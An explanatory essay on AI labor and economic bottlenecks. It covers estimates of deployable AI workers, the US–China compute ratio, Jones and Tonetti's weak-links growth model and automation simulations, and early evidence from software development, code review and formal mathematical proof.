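# Whether AI labor can remove the bottlenecks that limit its own value

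## The question: what limits the value of more AI workers, and what removing the limit would mean

An AI worker is one running copy of an AI system doing work that a person could do at a computer, such as writing software, reviewing a contract or planning an experiment. Once a company has trained a system, it can run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow. A country's deployable AI workforce is the number of copies it can run at once. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much a very large AI workforce would be worth.

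The disagreement arises because an economy needs more than work done at a computer. Houses need land and bricklayers, new drugs need trials on patients, and a data center needs a connection to the grid. If these things stay scarce, a country that doubles its AI workforce may gain very little. But AI workers could also design robots, search for substitute materials, draft permit applications and plan power plants, which would make these things less scarce. Whether and how soon this would happen matters for economic growth. It also matters for the rivalry between the United States and China, because the United States has several times as many AI chips as China and limits what China can buy.

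### From chips to workers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The size of an AI workforce is the number of chips times the tokens each chip produces in a day, divided by the tokens needed to do one person's daily work.

The research group Epoch AI filled in the numbers for OpenAI in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models (it used others for training and experiments), and these produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 40 million per chip. The last number, tokens per worker, is the soft one. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and on that basis OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. The model of the time, GPT-5, needed far more tokens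 than that to do real tasks. On software problems that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and arrived at a median of 7 million, which implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day:

480,000 chips × 40 million tokens per chip ÷ 2.7 million tokens per worker ≈ 7 million workers

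The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It also counts workers only on the tasks that AI could already do, so seven million AI workers of 2025 could not have taken over seven million whole jobs.

A year later, estimates were much higher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027. They found that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of the most capable models. Because copies can work nights and weekends, they would supply the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a model that needs less computing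 power, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies. These estimates are based on how many chips manufacturers could produce, and Li and Bye warn that construction could delay the total, because chips can't run any copies until they are installed in a finished building with power.

The AI workforce also grows faster than raw computing power. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch a lot of data from memory for each token, so memory often matters more than calculating speed. Li took this into account in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over the year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

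### The ten-to-one argument

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this mattered less than people supposed. Training one excellent model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, while the number of AI employees a country can run depends on its total computing capacity. Heim argued that the United States, with roughly ten times China's capacity, can put proportionally more AI employees to work in fields such as logistics, drug discovery and industrial robotics, and that the resulting gains in productivity and innovation compound into national power.

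The ten-to-one ratio was a round number. A chart in the same commentary gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, or between six and seven to one. Customs records now point to about the same ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

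The number of AI workers a country can run also depends on the type of chips it has and how efficient its software is. Somala pointed out in *Ban the H20* that older or weaker chips with plenty of memory can run models well even when they are poor for training them, and that efficient software lets a country get more from whatever hardware it has. A country with one fifteenth of its rival's chips and software thirty times as efficient would run twice as many copies, but only for as long as it kept that software advantage. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that is Somala's main example, published its methods, and an improvement that both sides can use doesn't change the ratio of workers.

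US export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and leading foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. TIME reported that a later rule made it possible to sell China one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. Heim argues that the controls matter because they limit how many AI workers China can run, even when its best models are as good as the American ones.

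The weakest step in this argument is the one from more AI employees to more national power, because it assumes that the additional employees have useful work to do. Drug discovery and industrial robotics, two of Heim's examples, both depend heavily on things that AI workers cannot produce at a computer.

### Pilots and planes

Economists call inputs complementary when production needs them together. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of an air force, which needs both pilots and planes. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposed asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. The inputs that complement intelligence include machines, energy, materials, permits and test results. The scarcest of these at a given time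 is the bottleneck.

The AI that Amodei had in mind is more capable than the AI worker defined above. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Amodei still expected five things to limit it. First, some processes in the outside world are slow. Cells take days to grow, and when each experiment builds on the last, a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose among them. Third, some systems are intrinsically complex. No one can make long-range predictions about a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity. Fourth, humans impose constraints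 through laws, habits and the behavior of governments, which in Amodei's view have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Fifth, physical law sets some absolute limits, for instance on how densely a chip can pack its transistors.

Amodei offered the list as a guess, and it reflects a scientist's concerns. It has no separate entry for ordinary shortages of things like factories, power lines or copper, although a shortage of planes is one of these.

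Amodei also claims that intelligence will at first be "heavily bottlenecked" by the other factors, but that later it increasingly "routes around" them, even if they never fully disappear. The evidence comes mostly from biology. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei therefore concludes that a larger number of talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The CRISPR story is decent evidence that good ideas were scarce in that area of science, but we can infer little from it about how quickly anyone can build a transmission line.

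*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a short reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but considers human, institutional and legal constraints more binding than he does, and so expects slower progress.

So far, AI workers themselves have been in short supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing 3.4 times a year, while demand, judged from rough proxies, was growing about ten times a year. On those numbers, chips were becoming the scarce input. But that demand came largely from uses such as software and web search, which face few physical constraints, and it may not keep pace. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the coming hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers'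 revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand speeds up, there will be a glut of AI workers, and prices would presumably fall.

### How tightly inputs are tied together

Pilots and planes are an extreme case, since a second pilot in the same seat adds almost nothing. Most inputs can replace each other to some degree, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If machines become 1 percent more expensive relative to AI workers and output stays the same, σ is the percentage by which firms increase the number of AI workers they use per machine. Firms need the two in fixed proportions if σ is zero, and can use them almost interchangeably if σ is very large.

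When σ is 1 or more, a firm that keeps adding AI workers to a fixed stock of machines can raise its output without limit, though perhaps slowly. When σ is below 1, output can only approach a ceiling set by the stock of machines, however many AI workers the firm adds. Economists speak of weak links in this second case because the scarcest task limits total output, and they have a formula for the ceiling.

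The value of σ depends on how long people have to adjust. An air force that loses half its planes this month can do almost nothing with the spare pilots, but over ten years it could redesign itself around missiles. A measurement taken over a few months or years may therefore exaggerate how rigid an economy is over twenty years. Amodei's claim that intelligence eventually gets around its limits implies that σ is much higher in the long run than in the short run, or that the scarce inputs themselves will grow.

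### How a bottleneck can go

There are four ways to remove a bottleneck, and Amodei gives an example of each. A machine can take over the scarce task, as when AI runs experiments through lab robots instead of waiting for human technicians. Researchers can replace the scarce input with a different one, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. They can expand the supply, as physicists could by building a bigger accelerator to get more data. Or a government can change a rule that limits the input, such as a requirement that slows clinical trials.

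AI workers can help more with some of these remedies than with others. They are well suited to finding a substitute, which is mostly thinking with some testing. Expanding supply takes concrete and steel however good the plans are, and automating physical work takes robots that somebody has to build. AI workers can draft a better rule in an afternoon, but a legislature or an agency still has to adopt it. When the bottleneck is a physical law, the only remedy is to find a design that the law doesn't limit.

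Getting past one bottleneck may also achieve less than it seems. A hypothetical drug company might be able to design 1,000 molecules a month, make 100 of them and test 120 in animals. More AI chemists at the design stage would not increase the number it tests. Robots that tripled the number it can make, to 300, would raise the number it makes and tests only from 100 to 120, because animal testing would become the new limit. A large advance in a single step, whether in robotics or in permitting, is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain in the output of the whole chain.

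The useful measure is therefore how long the whole set of limits takes to loosen. This transition length is the number of years from when AI can do most remote work at a competitive cost to when physical and institutional bottlenecks no longer cap the value of more AI workers. Something will still be scarce then, but its supply will be growing along with the AI workforce, so a country with more AI workers will get correspondingly more out of them. If the transition takes three years, a large lead in chips could soon become a large lead in factories and power plants. If it takes thirty, many of the extra AI workers will have little to do for most of that time, and a rival with fewer chips will have decades to obtain more.

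### Two views of the transition

On one view, shortages of other inputs will limit the value of AI workers only briefly. Labor has always been one of the limits on growth, and a country can't double its population in a year, but it can double its stock of AI chips. Epoch AI describes this as the core of the case for explosive growth. People who hold this view can accept that AI workers will run into shortages at first, but they point out that labor and machines produce most scarce inputs. Engineers design power plants, crews build them, technicians run tests, and officials read applications. A huge AI workforce could take over the desk work almost at once. It would also design robots for the physical work, and robots can help build more robots and the factories that make them. Each shortage would raise the reward for ending it, and an enormous supply of skilled labor would be available to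 try. The bottlenecks would then end within years, and the country with the most AI workers would get past them first.

On the other view, the limits will last for decades. Computing grows faster than construction, biological processes and legislation can move, and because thinking and physical capacity are complements, each additional AI worker adds less as their number rises. A growing share of the benefits would go to the owners of whatever land, machines or energy is still scarce. People who hold this view expect AI to be very useful but doubt that it can speed up the slowest steps, since most of the remedies depend on the same scarce resources. Robots need factories, factories need power, and power plants need sites, equipment and the consent of people who live nearby. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time, such as a trial that must follow patients for five years. Even when AI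 workers find an answer quickly, firms have to reorganize around it and governments have to allow it, and some of them will prefer not to change.

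## How much unlimited cognitive labor adds, with other tasks fixed and with automation spreading

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how far output can rise when σ is below 1 and AI does all desk work for free. They then simulate what happens as machines take over other work too. The paper is a draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. The figures below are from the March 29, 2026 version unless dated otherwise.

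### The ceiling when other tasks stay fixed

Jones and Tonetti describe production as a long list of tasks, every one of which is necessary. Total output is

Y = Z × [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i, αᵢ is that task's weight, and Σ sums over all tasks. Z is anything that raises overall productivity, such as better quality. The elasticity σ here applies to tasks rather than to workers and machines. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative.

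With two tasks of equal weight and σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, and (leaving out Z) the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). A firm that does one unit of each task produces one unit of output. If it does ten units of the first task and still only one of the second, it produces about 1.8. With a million units of the first, it produces just under 2, and it can't reach 2 without doing more of the second.

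The ceiling for a whole economy follows in the same way. Suppose AI makes a group of tasks infinitely productive, and these tasks account for a share s of all costs. Because the exponent is negative, an infinite amount of a task adds zero to the sum in brackets. In a competitive market each task's part of that sum equals its share of costs, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

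new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

About two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work that could be done remotely at a computer, so s is 1/3. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinitely productive cognitive labor would raise GDP by about 19% (the paper reports 18%). With σ at 0.5, GDP would rise by 50%. At 0.75 it would become 3.4 times as large, and at 1 it could grow without limit. If only software, which is 2% of GDP, became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5 and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3.

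Most of the gain comes early. In the production function, again with s at 1/3 and σ at 0.3, doubling cognitive work raises output by 14%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by almost 19%. If one of two equal countries doubles its cognitive work and the other multiplies it by 20, the second has ten times as much cognitive work but is only about 4% richer. On these assumptions, the ten-to-one advantage that Heim described would be worth little until the rest of the economy changed.

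The ceiling depends on σ, and the evidence for σ is indirect. Jones and Tonetti take its value from studies of how readily firms replace workers with machines. One survey of these studies finds an average of 0.3, while two recent papers estimate values from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti's January draft used 0.5 and cited the same survey, but a later version uses 0.2, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, the ceiling is 50% when σ is 0.5, 19% when it is 0.3, and 11% when it is 0.2. The share of cognitive work is uncertain too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) also puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labor at 19%, but with cognitive labor as half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). With that share, the formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2.

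Computers provide a second piece of evidence. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If tasks could easily replace one another, that share should have grown as computing became much cheaper. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7. At 0.7, free cognitive labor would make the economy 2.6 times as large.

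Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu reached a similar conclusion, which they call "intelligence saturation", in a 2025 working paper for the Brookings Institution. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which works out how to act well. Because the two are complements, the return to additional intelligence falls toward zero however fast AI grows, unless physical capacity grows as well. Their model uses the same kind of production function, with two large tasks instead of many small ones, so it restates the argument more than it supports it. But it also includes the movement of workers into the physical sector as AI takes over the intelligence sector, a shift the ceiling formula leaves out.

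### What changes when machines take over more tasks

The ceiling formula holds fixed which tasks machines do. Over decades this is unrealistic, and Jones and Tonetti drop the assumption in the rest of their paper. They write the output of each task as

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

where Kᵢ is the machinery that firms assign to the task, Lᵢ is the number of people, and the two ψ's are how much a unit of each can do. The plus sign means that machines and people are interchangeable within a task, even though the tasks themselves are not interchangeable. Firms use whichever is cheaper. When a machine improves enough, or wages rise enough, they hand the task over.

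For this reason, σ is no longer the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If wages rise, firms can shift a little toward tasks that machines already do, and they can also give machines some tasks that people used to do. σ governs only the first response, so across the whole economy machines replace workers more readily than σ alone would imply. The published estimates include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ. A low σ is compatible with machines replacing nearly everyone, because it means only that the economy needs all of the tasks.

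The moment of handover adds nothing to productivity, since at that moment the machine and the person cost the same. The benefit comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people do. In the American private business sector since 1950, machines gained on people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into a baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that helps across the board, and a boost from machines:

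productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income × machines' lead in yearly improvement)

With their numbers, this is roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the actual record. They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on a new task, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. When machines improve only on a fixed set of tasks, growth runs into the ceiling and machines earn a shrinking share of income.

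The share of past growth credited to automation depends on how automation is defined. Handing tasks to machines accounts for none of it by itself. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by the two economists, puts automation's share of economic growth at around half. But the historical exercise gives some support to people who expect much from AI. Most of the growth since 1950 came from machines taking on new tasks, according to the same model that yields a gain of only 19% from free desk work.

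### Dating seventy years of automation with ChatGPT

Government accounts record output, wages and capital income for about 60 American industries, but not the automated share, which is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to estimate it from the literature on each industry, but decided that this would take too long and used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

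They first asked the model to list 100 or more tasks in each sector. Each task had to be essential, possible in principle for people to do, and part of the work both in 1950 and today. For cars, the examples included engine assembly, windshield installation and managing the factory. They then asked the model to judge whether machines did each task in each decade, and to give a percentage for partly automated tasks. The automated share is the average over all tasks. For private business, it rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

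The results depend heavily on these estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halved the speed of automation, the minimum lead of machines over people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removed most of the case that machines drive growth. In January they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In March they still planned to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The results also depend on the requirement that every task already existed in 1950, which excludes work such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti count new methods as better ways of doing old tasks, which keeps the model simple but may hide bottlenecks that new technology creates.

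### Three long-run cases, at two speeds

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, new ideas improve the machines, and the machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. This raises output, which pays for more research. They consider three ways this process could end.

In the first case, machines eventually do every task. Output then no longer depends on the number of people, capital builds more capital, and growth explodes. In the second, machines never manage some tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples are caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Output may still grow very large, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti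 set at 0.5% a year. In the third, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, and growth may or may not explode.

Each case has a slower and a faster version. The slower one extends the historical pattern in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. The three cases look almost the same for about 75 years, so during that time a country's growth figures would not show whether it was heading for explosive growth or stagnation.

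The faster speed treats AI as a break with the past. Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The simulation starts in 2020, but the United States has not grown at 4.2% a year since then, so that date is better read as about 40 years after such a break begins. Jones's slides for a talk in May showed a faster path, with 13% growth in 2040. Infinite income is impossible, but the model produces it because it contains only people, machines and ideas, and no land, fuel or ore that could run out.

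Whether growth explodes in the third case depends on how strongly output feeds back on itself through research. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with Φ (phi), the percentage by which income per person rises, through new ideas and automation, when total output grows by 1%. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate of Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth causes a larger one. Φ is 2.06 using the computer-industry numbers and 0.95 using the private-business numbers. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 means that growth settles at 19% a year, though only in the very distant future.

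A value of 0.95 is so close to 1 that the long-run prediction is fragile. The main simulation was above the threshold in the January draft and below it in the March draft. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. Projected output in 2060 was 19% above trend in January and 13% above in March.

### What the freed workers would do

The ceiling formula assumes that people whose jobs AI takes over contribute nothing more. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that they would move to the tasks that machines can't do. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that if people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. (Binder also estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, which is a separate question.)

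The weak-links model can test this. Suppose all tasks have equal weight and people do all of them at the start, with the same number of people on each. Machines then become infinitely productive at everything except a share u of the tasks. The automated tasks drop out of the sum, and output becomes (1/u)^(σ/(1−σ)) times the amount of each remaining task. If workers stay where they are, that amount doesn't change, and

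gain = (1/u)^(σ/(1−σ))

If all the freed workers spread themselves over the remaining tasks, each task has 1/u times as many people as before. Multiplying by this extra factor gives

gain = (1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

Neither formula is a forecast. They are calculations from the model, and with σ at 0.3 they give these multiples of the original output:

| Tasks left to people | Workers stay put | All freed workers move |
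|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 in 20 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.2 | 720 |

Binder's figure of 20 is what the second formula gives when σ is zero, the most rigid case possible. So the objection requires workers to be able to change jobs, but not tasks to be easy to replace. Even if only one in ten of the freed workers moved to the last twentieth of tasks, those tasks would have almost three times as many people as before, and output would rise about tenfold instead of 3.6-fold.

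However, there are good reasons to discount the figure of 72. It starts from an economy in which people do every task, but machines already do 81% of tasks by ChatGPT's dating. If people go from doing 19% of tasks to 5%, the number of workers per task rises less than fourfold, and the model gives a gain of eight to nine times. The calculation also assumes that a former claims adjuster can rewire buildings as well as an electrician.

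The case in which AI takes over only desk work is probably closer to what would happen first. Suppose all the former desk workers took physical jobs and did them as well as existing workers. Since desk work and physical work each account for a third of the economy, the physical workforce would double. With σ at 0.3 and no additional machines, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Machines would then be the bottleneck, and the freed workers couldn't replace raw materials such as copper. If the number of machines doubled as well, output would reach 2.4 times its original level.

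Jones and Tonetti's simulations already include freed workers moving to other tasks. As machines take over, the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks, which is a large part of why growth speeds up at all. Binder's argument is therefore a good reply to the 19% ceiling, but not to the slow growth in the simulations.

### Work that growth can do without

In the weak-links model, every task is essential, even professional sports. The economist Pascual Restrepo has questioned this by distinguishing bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from accessory work, which may be valuable but can stay at the same level while the economy grows. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power. Under this assumption, as computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, people may keep some of the accessory work, and output rises with computing power.

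The distinction helps sort Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people. An electrician may well be a bottleneck for a country that wants to build factories, but a football player isn't. Neither is a kindergarten teacher, at least while the country is building up its industry, although someone still has to look after the remaining workers' children. Bayesian Investor similarly expects any tasks that resist automation to be ones that industrial expansion doesn't need.

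Whether this makes fast growth possible depends on the measure. If people keep wanting human nurses and teachers, these services will become expensive compared with manufactured goods and take up a growing share of GDP, and measured growth will slow even while factories multiply. Economists call this cost disease. In a contest between countries, the number of factories, power plants and drones matters more than GDP, and a shortage of nurses limits that number much less. The weak-links model covers total output, so it probably understates how quickly a country could expand the parts that matter most in such a contest.

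### What sets the speed

When workers are free to move, the speed of automation matters more than σ. Jones and Tonetti show that, as long as labor's share of income holds steady, income per person grows at a small baseline rate plus x/(1−σ), where x is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over in a year. At the historical x of 1.7%, the second term is between 1.7% and 3.4% a year for any σ from 0 to 0.5. If x were 13% and σ were 0.3, the term would be about 19% a year. The formula assumes there are enough machines to do the tasks they take over. If machines are scarce, their owners collect a larger share of income, and growth is lower.

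Cutting people's share of tasks from 19% to 5% in ten years would require a rate x of 13%. The same fall would take almost 80 years at the historical rate and about 32 at the computer industry's rate. So the disagreement over how long the transition will take is largely about x. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues have a model with bottlenecks in which growth can still become infinite if automation advances fast enough.

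Jones and Tonetti choose the speed of AI automation to match the past speed of automation, either in business as a whole or in one unusually fast industry, rather than deriving it from anything known about AI. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much work by itself. They also choose the fraction of tasks machines will never do, and they try several values because the historical record fits all of them.

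Commenting on the January draft, Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that little in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines on all tasks in a fixed pattern. Nobody in it can aim research at a bottleneck, although companies would have good reason to, and AI can't improve itself any faster than it improves other machines, such as tractors. This seems to me Coey's best criticism, since deliberately removing bottlenecks is what a large AI workforce would be for.

 

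*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) comes closer to including such a response. In its model, machines improve at a task by collecting data on it. When tasks are complements, firms put more of their capital into the tasks with the least data, so machines keep improving where they are weakest and the automated share keeps rising. The model shows how effort could shift toward bottlenecks, but it does not estimate how many years this would take.

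Jones and Tonetti assume, from studies of past research, that ideas get considerably harder to find as they accumulate. Coey also doubts that past research is a reliable guide here, because AI may make it easier to combine earlier work. Changing the parameter for this difficulty from −2 to −1 raises Φ in the slower simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, well into the explosive range. Adding a separate stock of digital workers, another of Coey's proposals, would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely on any task they are able to do. Digital workers would help only if they multiplied faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines can't. Finally, Coey suggests that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together, in which case better AI would speed up even the work that people keep. Coey admits that these extensions are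 much easier to propose than to build.

The forecasts of fast growth also rest on assumptions about speed. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones to the arrival of robots that can do general physical work, which it expects around 2030. Part of its evidence is that the length of tasks AI can complete at a computer is increasing rapidly, and it simply claims that the pattern carries over to physical tasks. The blog also holds that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. That goes too far, because if energy becomes the scarce input, how easily other inputs can replace it matters just as much. Binder starts from AI that can already do all human cognitive work, and expects that the last tasks will probably be automated by the time the economy has grown 20-fold.

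*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that expert forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Jones's favorite example of why to expect slow change is the self-driving car, which has been in development for more than 20 years since a famous robot race in 2005. It fairly illustrates how long one physical task can take to automate even when the reward is enormous, but for most of those years engineers had much weaker AI.

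## What happened where AI labor is already plentiful

In software, mathematics and AI research, AI workers already produce far more than people could a few years ago. Somebody still has to check the work, choose among the results or run experiments, so these fields give some idea of what happens to the next bottleneck when cognitive labor suddenly becomes abundant. This evidence is more direct than Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which use data from before AI could do much by itself. But it covers short periods, and none of it comes from factories.

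### From more code to more software

Software reaches its users in several steps. A programmer writes lines of code in files and saves each set of related changes as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request, a proposed change that another programmer usually reviews before it enters the project. Now and then the project publishes a release, a numbered version that people can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what AI does to each step. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for sharing code, and worked out from public traces and Microsoft's internal records when each one started using an AI tool. They then compared each adopter's weekly output with that of a similarly active developer exactly one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The tools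 were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that work while a programmer watches, and agents that finish a task alone. For developers who adopted all three, output rose by these multiples:

| Step | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The first number probably overstates AI's contribution, because AI tends to write wordier code than people do. Wordiness doesn't affect the number of commits, which rose by 180%, or releases, which rose by only 30%.

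The gain shrank along the chain because people still did much of the later work. Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-links model to the autocomplete results and found a σ of about 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort in the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. The model is very simple, and Demirer and colleagues treat the estimate as suggestive. With the fitted values, unlimited free code would raise releases by less than 10% if AI helped with nothing else. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised them by about 10%. The newer agents raised them by 30% because they also put together commits and open pull requests, taking over some of the steps that had limited autocomplete's effect. The bottleneck moved along the chain within about three years but didn't disappear.

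Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled. Yet each month's new apps together got no more use in their first three months than those of earlier months had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be bad, or people may have limited attention for new apps, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Better AI programmers could fix the first problem but not the second. App store figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which would matter most to a country that wanted to run its factories better.

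### Who reviews the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a single company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double pull requests per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44, so the company met its target in the tenth month. Not all of the increase was due to AI. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month, gives a more cautious estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

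The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI then took over a large part of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In many of the remaining human reviews, the reviewer only clicked the approve button. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

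The company coped by sending less work through careful human review, which never became faster. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, even for the same author, month and size. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the worst point in 2025, and this figure came down again in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human review, the figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

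Whether this removed the bottleneck depends on what review was for. If it was meant to keep bad code out, AI seems to have done the job about as well, because developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that has become harder to maintain. Programmers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it, and He and colleagues could not measure how much of that learning the company lost.

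The company had nearly every advantage, including no limit on AI spending and a lot of new code. In projects that dated from before 2022, the estimated gain in output from adopting AI was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Elsewhere, people still bear the burden of reviewing code. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which had 239 valid responses, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Respondents also complained about low-effort submissions from newcomers.

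### A proof that no one had to read

Mathematics has a much better way of checking, which is formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software. The most popular system is Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a relatively small program, accepts or rejects every step.

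On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who managed 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to read them.

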